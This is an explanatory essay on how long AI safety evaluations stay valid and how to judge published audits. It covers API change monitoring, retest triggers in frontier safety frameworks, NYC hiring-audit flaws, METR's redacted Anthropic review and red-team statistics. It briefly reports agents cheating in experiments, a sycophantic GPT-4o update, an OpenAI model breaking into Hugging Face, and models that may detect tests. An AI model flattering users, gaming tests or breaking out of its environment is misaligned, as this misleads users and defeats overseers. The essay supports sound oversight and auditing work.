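Before a language model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could pick, and some providers report these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly sends the same short prompt, asks for a single token and checks whether the probabilities have changed by more than their usual noise. The researchers ran it every hour for over four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests to a provider's model. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which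 users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about the changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

So about 15% of the endpoints seem to have changed in roughly four months. If that rate continued, and each endpoint was equally likely to change, about 39% would change within a year of an audit. A shift in the probabilities doesn't show that a model's behavior got worse, though, and some of these changes may not have been noticeable to users.

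A single sentence in the prompt greatly changed how often agents cheated in the experiments by Vaid and peralice. A developer can make an edit that small to a live product in minutes.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update also changed a released model's behavior without changing its name. OpenAI now warns in its system cards that it is "continually iterating" on its models, so scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those first published.

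### A year compared with the pace of releases

New model names also appear quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. That makes at least six numbered versions in eleven months, or about one every two months. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, then lists GPT-6 Cyber on November 5.

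Under a one-year rule, an audit done the day GPT-5 was released would still have been valid when GPT-5.6 came out. OpenAI itself runs new tests on each major model. The problem is greater for a hospital or school that approves "ChatGPT" once a year, because the product keeps its name while the model behind it changes.

### What developers say will trigger a new test

The largest developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, covers at least 12 such policies and finds that nine of them address how often to test. Besides the Preparedness Framework, the main current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). They set these triggers:

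| Framework | By date | By change |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | A Risk Report every three to six months | A separate analysis when a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | No fixed interval | Every new frontier model, and updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined" |
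| Frontier Safety Framework (Google) | No fixed interval | "Meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |

Most of these triggers depend on how capable the new version is, which is hard to know without testing it. Google deals with this by running a quicker check after each round of later training, using measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run a light version of its tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model.

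A developer that tests an update only when it expects a big change risks underestimating what the updated model can do. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

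A model can also become less safe without becoming more capable. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter people, which doesn't increase its ability to help build weapons, so the update would probably not have triggered a new assessment under any of the capability rules. These frameworks are meant for catastrophic risks, and developers handle ordinary misbehavior separately, so a company's rules for retesting may not cover every kind of harm.

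Some of the exceptions are broad. At its six-month check, OpenAI doesn't consider it necessary to update its report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI releases a new version about every two months, so this exception could apply nearly half the time, and people may keep using the older model. The Preparedness Framework also exempts most models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distills from a model below its "High" level of capability. (To distill a model is to train another, usually smaller, model to imitate it.) This exception has narrowed as models have improved. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so versions derived from them don't qualify for the exception for those risks.

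The frameworks change quickly too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A report that a model stayed below a threshold therefore needs to specify the version of that threshold.

### Testing by date, by change or all the time

| When to test again | What it catches | What it misses |
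|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Gradual changes, including ones that nobody noticed or reported | Anything that happens between two dates |
| After a listed change | Known alterations, before they reach many people | Changes in users, and alterations that nobody listed or disclosed |
| Continuously | Sudden or gradual changes in whatever the developer measures | Harms that the developer doesn't measure, and very rare ones |

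A fixed date works best if the interval depends on how close the last result was to the limit. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its dangerous levels of capability, to warn it when a model might reach such a level before the next full assessment. The same idea gives a simple estimate of how long a result can last:

months until the next test = (limit − score) / (expected gain per month)

If the limit is 60 points, the model scores 48, and its developer expects new versions to gain 3 points a month, the result holds for four months. If they gain 6 points a month, it holds for only two. This estimate assumes steady progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. If that happened, no interval calculated this way would be safe.

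Testing after each change gives the earliest warning, but it relies on the developer to notice and admit the change. Outsiders can check for changes to some extent. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for customers who see only a model's answers. The customer records answers to some prompts, sends the same prompts later and looks for a difference, while trying to limit false alarms and costs.

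Continuous measurement extends this to the whole product. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as change-point detection, the statistical problem of quickly detecting when a stream of numbers starts to behave differently. The numbers could be weekly failure rates or the share of conversations about health. According to the paper, a change may come from the users' prompts, the model, its tools or the rules on what it should refuse, so an alarm shows only that someone needs to investigate.

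### Is it too expensive to test every small change?

Developers can reasonably object that no company could have experts spend weeks attacking every new version of a model. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, which would be about 1,750 a year. Close monitoring also takes more computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system, which checks a model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds about 20%. OpenAI now requires this system when training its most capable models.

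Detecting a change can cost far less than finding out whether it is dangerous. The monitor in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices the researchers used, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. At $3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received, a request with one token each way costs $0.000015, so a year of hourly requests (8,760) costs about 13 cents.

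That monitor can't tell whether a model has started giving bad advice, but a small fixed set of prompts can. Suppose a developer picks 200 prompts and collects five answers to each every week. At release, 20 of the 1,000 answers are bad, a rate of 2%. The developer then keeps a running total, using a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

new total = max(0, old total + bad answers this week − 25)

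An alarm sounds when the total goes above 10. As long as the model averages 20 bad answers a week, the total keeps falling back to zero, and a false alarm occurs about once in ten years. If the rate doubles to 4%, the alarm sounds in the first week about three times out of four. A rise to 3% takes about three weeks to detect on average.

If each prompt and answer takes 500 tokens, the answers cost $7.50 a week at the same prices. An AI grader adds about $3 a week, which brings the total to around $550 a year, plus the time someone spends checking the grader.

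Using the same 200 prompts every week makes the comparison between weeks more precise, because the prompts can't have become harder. The sample is too narrow to give a good estimate of how often the model fails in real use. Reusing the prompts also gives the developer an incentive to cheat by training the model on them, so someone outside the training team should keep them secret and replace a few at a time.

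This kind of test can't detect very rare failures. If the rate of dangerous answers rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the expected number in a week's test rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the developer will very likely see none. For harms this rare, the developer should run a full test after any change to the training or safeguards, even when the weekly numbers look normal.

### An expiry clause

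Evaluators can put these rules in the report itself, in a clause that states when the result lapses. OpenAI does something similar under the Frontier Governance Framework, recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold". The framework gives examples of what would make OpenAI update a report, such as a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, but it gives no figures.

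Here is what a more exact clause might look like for an invented chatbot that answers questions about health:

| Part of the clause | Example |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | The model's March 2 snapshot, system prompt 14 and output filter 6, with web search on and memory off |
| What they found | Bad advice in 20 of 1,000 answers |
| Last valid date | September 2 |
| Changes that void the result at once | Further training, turning on memory, a tool that can act for the user, or a weaker filter |
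| Changes that require the 200 prompts within two days | A new system prompt, compression or an update to web search |
| Rates that trigger a full test | A running total above 10, or questions about medication rising from 5% to more than 10% of conversations |
| Who is told, and when | The head of safety and the outside evaluator within one day, and companies that use the chatbot within three |
| What happens until the new test is done | The developer restores the last version with a valid result |

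Suppose the developer edits the system prompt in May. The next weekly test finds 34 bad answers, which brings the total to 9, just short of an alarm. The following week's test finds 31, which raises the total to 15 and sets off the alarm. The developer now has to tell the people on the list and run a full test, even though neither week's result looked dramatic on its own.

Deciding which changes void the result takes some judgment. If every edit does, the developer will soon ignore the clause or stop recording edits. If only "significant" changes do, the developer can decide that nothing was significant. It helps to list items that have either changed or not, such as the filter's version number, and to use the 200 prompts to judge how large a change is.

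The fallback matters because a full test may take weeks. Vadlamani and colleagues note that problems in a system already in use need quick corrections, which rules out retraining the whole model. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. But an older version is a safe choice only if its test result is still valid. If the developer has since added memory and new tools to the product, nobody has tested the old model with them.

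## Judging the published report: who tested, what is missing and what a pass proves

Most people who rely on an audit or a safety evaluation never see the test. A job applicant, or a hospital considering buying a chatbot, sees a published report or sometimes just a sentence claiming that the system passed. They have to work out from that how much testing someone did and what conclusions the result supports.

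### What 116 bias audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every bias audit the researchers could find under New York City's hiring law from July 2023, when the city began enforcing it, to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The search and analysis took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public collection and employers post their audits in different places and formats. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results.

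The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because not all such software falls under it and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs does.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. For the other 9%, the researchers couldn't tell which kind of data was used. In some audits, the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator. When scores are random, about half of every large group will land above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

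Real records can mislead too, because a vendor may pool them from several employers. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. The first advances 50% of each group. The second sets a higher bar on a different part of the score and advances 50% of the men but only 30% of the women. The pooled rates are 50% and 40%, an impact ratio of 0.8, and both employers can post that figure even though the second employer's own ratio is 0.6. An employer can also post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results.

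Basic facts were often missing. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it, and in 62% they couldn't find the job it was used for. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Some auditors had divided by another group's rate instead.

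### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to leave them out of the impact ratios and publish how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could change each result. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must be in this range:

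s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

At both ends of the range, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected all of them at the low end and selected all of them at the high end.

If a tool selected 45 of 100 known members of a group, and the highest rate for any group is 50%, the published impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, well above four-fifths. But if there are also 60 applicants whose group is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/160 (28.1%) to 105/160 (65.6%). Dividing by 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.56 and 1.31.

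The high end isn't reassuring either. At 65.6%, this group would have the highest selection rate, and the group with the 50% rate would have an impact ratio of only 0.76.

Across the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is deliberately a worst case, since the same unknown people can't belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as known ones. If the group in the example makes up a quarter of the known applicants, it gets 15 of the 60 unknown ones, and its impact ratio is between 0.78 and 1.04. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. After reviewing research on how employers collect this information, they doubted that the proportions would match so closely.

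Both percentages show how many of the published results could be overturned if the missing people were included, not how many tools fall short of the four-fifths rule.

An auditor can easily narrow the range, because the employer knows whether the tool selected each applicant whose race is unknown. Suppose the tool selected 27 of the 60. The impact ratio is at worst 0.68, if the group includes all 33 rejected applicants and none of the 27, and at best 1.13, if it includes all 27 and none of the 33. This range is much smaller than before. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the range and the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown.

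### "Passed" labels and a weak enforcer

New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an audit under it has no pass mark. Some companies announced a pass anyway. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. That record is weak evidence about the tools, because it would look the same if clients with bad results never published their audits.

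Another audit used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result for the tool green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the researchers could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit.

The city was supposed to catch reports that didn't meet the law's requirements. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concern compliance with the law, so they don't show that 17 tools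 discriminated.

The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

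### Who chose the tests, and what they left out

Under New York's law, someone outside the company at least does the calculations, whereas AI developers run many of their own safety evaluations and publish the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to companies "checking their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. When a developer gives outsiders access to non-public information, the terms of access are rarely public, and the developer can influence what the outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. A reader should therefore find out who chose the tests and whether the developer could have kept a bad result out of the report.

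Published numbers are often incomplete. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses in 4 of 328 cases, or 1.2%. But the company had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its answers was harmful, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. People who use a chatbot receive individual answers, so they would want to know the rate per answer.

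Developers' reports also have the kind of missing data that Gerchick and colleagues found. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, left out temporary chats and business accounts. But the worst-case range is not much use for rare failures. Suppose a developer has data on 60% of conversations and finds 15 failures per 100,000. If every excluded conversation failed, the overall rate would be just over 40%, which is implausibly high.

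It is more useful to ask how bad the excluded conversations would have to be to change the decision. If the developer's limit is 30 failures per 100,000, the rate r in the excluded conversations that would just reach it is

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × r = 30, so r = 52.5

The model stays under the limit unless it fails at least 3.5 times as often in the excluded conversations as in the others. A reader might find such a difference plausible for temporary chats, which may contain more misuse, but less plausible for business accounts. A developer can publish this calculation without revealing any conversations.

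### An assessment with most of its evidence redacted

Sometimes evidence is missing from a report because the developer removed it. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have the same difficulty deciding how far to trust this conclusion as they do with tests of how a model behaves.

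METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

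According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed this, and also that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

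A reader can't check METR's main conclusion, but can see what kinds of evidence are missing and why. The notice is also informative because it varies between reports. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk from AI agents inside four companies, the notice says that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That report's conclusions therefore rest much more on evidence the public can read.

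Access to a company's private reports can reveal differences from its public statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

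The distinction mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

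### Is the outsider independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

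METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR is therefore willing to publish unwelcome findings, but we can't tell whether it would have been harsher if it did not need Anthropic's permission to return, a pressure that METR acknowledges.

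Brundage and colleagues propose rules like those for financial auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with AI companies and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. In New York, nobody inspected the auditors' work until the Comptroller's review.

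They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

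Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing. Companies don't make standard claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Outsiders who can see only an auditor's verdict can't help develop better methods. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that some details have to stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. Both points seem right, so they favor publishing the evidence wherever possible and using a notice like METR's for the rest.

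### How much access an audit needs

The access an auditor needs also depends on the harm. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks. They varied how many queries the auditor could make, how large its network was, and how far its access extended into the audited model's internal layers.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a simple model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger network helped more than access to the model's internals. In the second, a developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the substitution. Internal access made the decisive difference. The third task was to detect lies by four language models. Access to the first internal layer was crucial, while more data and computing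 power helped modestly. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on.

The models in the first two tasks were tiny, so the results don't establish how much access auditors of a leading AI model would need. They suggest that rules written for hiring audits could give people who test for deception too little access. An outsider can measure a hiring tool's selection rate from its outputs alone, but may need to look inside a chatbot to tell whether it is lying or whether its developer has doctored the answers.

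In practice, outsiders may get much less. After one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

State laws are starting to require more. California's SB 53 defines critical incidents so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety and reporting requirements for companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue, according to GLACIS, a compliance vendor. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according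 to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York City's experience suggests that such a law will achieve little if nobody checks the quality of the audits.

### What a pass can support

Kaur sets out three conditions that a test must meet before anyone can draw a conclusion about real use:

| Condition | What the report has to show |
|---|---|
| Statistical sufficiency | The test was large enough to detect a failure rate that matters |
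| Distributional validity | The test prompts resemble what people will send |
| Structural generalization | The model avoids the harm itself, and not just the particular wordings in the test |

For the first condition, Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, in which the model never fails. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.57%. How much this result should change a reader's mind depends on how common the failure would be in an unsafe model. Suppose a reader thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean tests, the chance that it is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possibilities are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

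Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the prompts come in families of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, a standard approximation divides the sample size by

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%.

A larger test can't make up for the wrong prompts. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But benchmarks of harmful requests are supposed to differ from ordinary conversations, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

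A model fails the third condition if it refuses a request in plain English but complies when someone translates it, encodes it or puts it into a story. An evaluator can test for this with reworded prompts and with attacks the developer did not know about.

Unlike a pass, a failure is informative without any of this. If a model gives instructions for a scam and someone can reproduce the result, the model can give such instructions under those conditions, however strange the prompt was. A pass can only put an upper limit on how often the failure occurs, so it can't prove that the model will never fail. Even that limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

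A red team's failure to break a model is also hard to interpret without knowing how good the team is. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptably safe models, the odds fall by only a third. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same attacks on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and publishing the success rate. Developers often have such a model but almost never report this figure. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it involved hundreds of prompts, because the attackers learn from each answer.

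### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer announces: "Our assistant has passed rigorous safety testing and does not help with scams." Nobody could check this or find out later that it was false. Here is a version that a reader could use, with invented details:

> On March 2, we tested the current version of our assistant, with its filters on, on 520 requests for help with scams. We picked them at random from the English requests we found in February's conversations, excluding business accounts and temporary chats. The assistant answered each request once, and two people who don't work for us found no harmful help in any of the answers. If the requests are independent, the assistant helps with less than 0.57% of requests like these, with 95% confidence. We did not test other languages, longer conversations or deliberate attempts to get around the filters, and we can't rule out that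 the assistant detected the test. The result expires on September 2, or earlier if we change the model or its filters.

The new claim is much weaker but more useful. If users send 5,000 such requests a day, the result allows for up to 28 harmful answers a day, and the developer or a regulator can decide whether that is acceptable. A bank whose customers mostly speak Spanish would know it needs another test. A critic could ask how the developer found the requests in February's conversations, since a search that missed disguised requests would have made the test too easy.

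The longer version takes little extra work, because the developer must already know most of these facts to have run the test. Regulators and large customers have a reason to ask for it, because the company's marketing department may prefer the shorter one.

### Can a weak audit do more harm than good?

*Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to *Gender Shades*, is the best evidence that audits work. It found large improvements at all three companies that the first audit had named.

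In the first audit, unlike most of those in New York, outside researchers chose the photographs and the groups, named the companies and published the failures. They could do this without the companies' permission because they needed only the software's outputs. The published failures gave the companies something specific to fix, even though the photographs were of members of parliament, who aren't typical of everyone whose face the software would analyze. The follow-up used the same photographs, so it can't show how much the software improved on other ones.

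Critics of weak audits fear that companies will use them as a reason to do nothing further. An employer can answer a worried applicant by pointing to a "passed" label, and a hospital may skip its own test of a chatbot because the developer has already done one. If the earlier test was poor, people who rely on the label are worse off than if they had known that nobody had tested the system properly.

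Neither Gerchick and colleagues nor the Comptroller measured whether New York's law made hiring fairer, so their findings don't show whether its weak audits are better than none. But both could find the faults only because employers had to publish the audits. For instance, the researchers could show how fragile many of the impact ratios were because the audits included the numbers of unknown applicants. If a developer reports only that its model passed, outsiders can't recalculate the result. A hospital or employer that receives such a report should ask for the underlying counts, and run its own test if the developer won't provide them.
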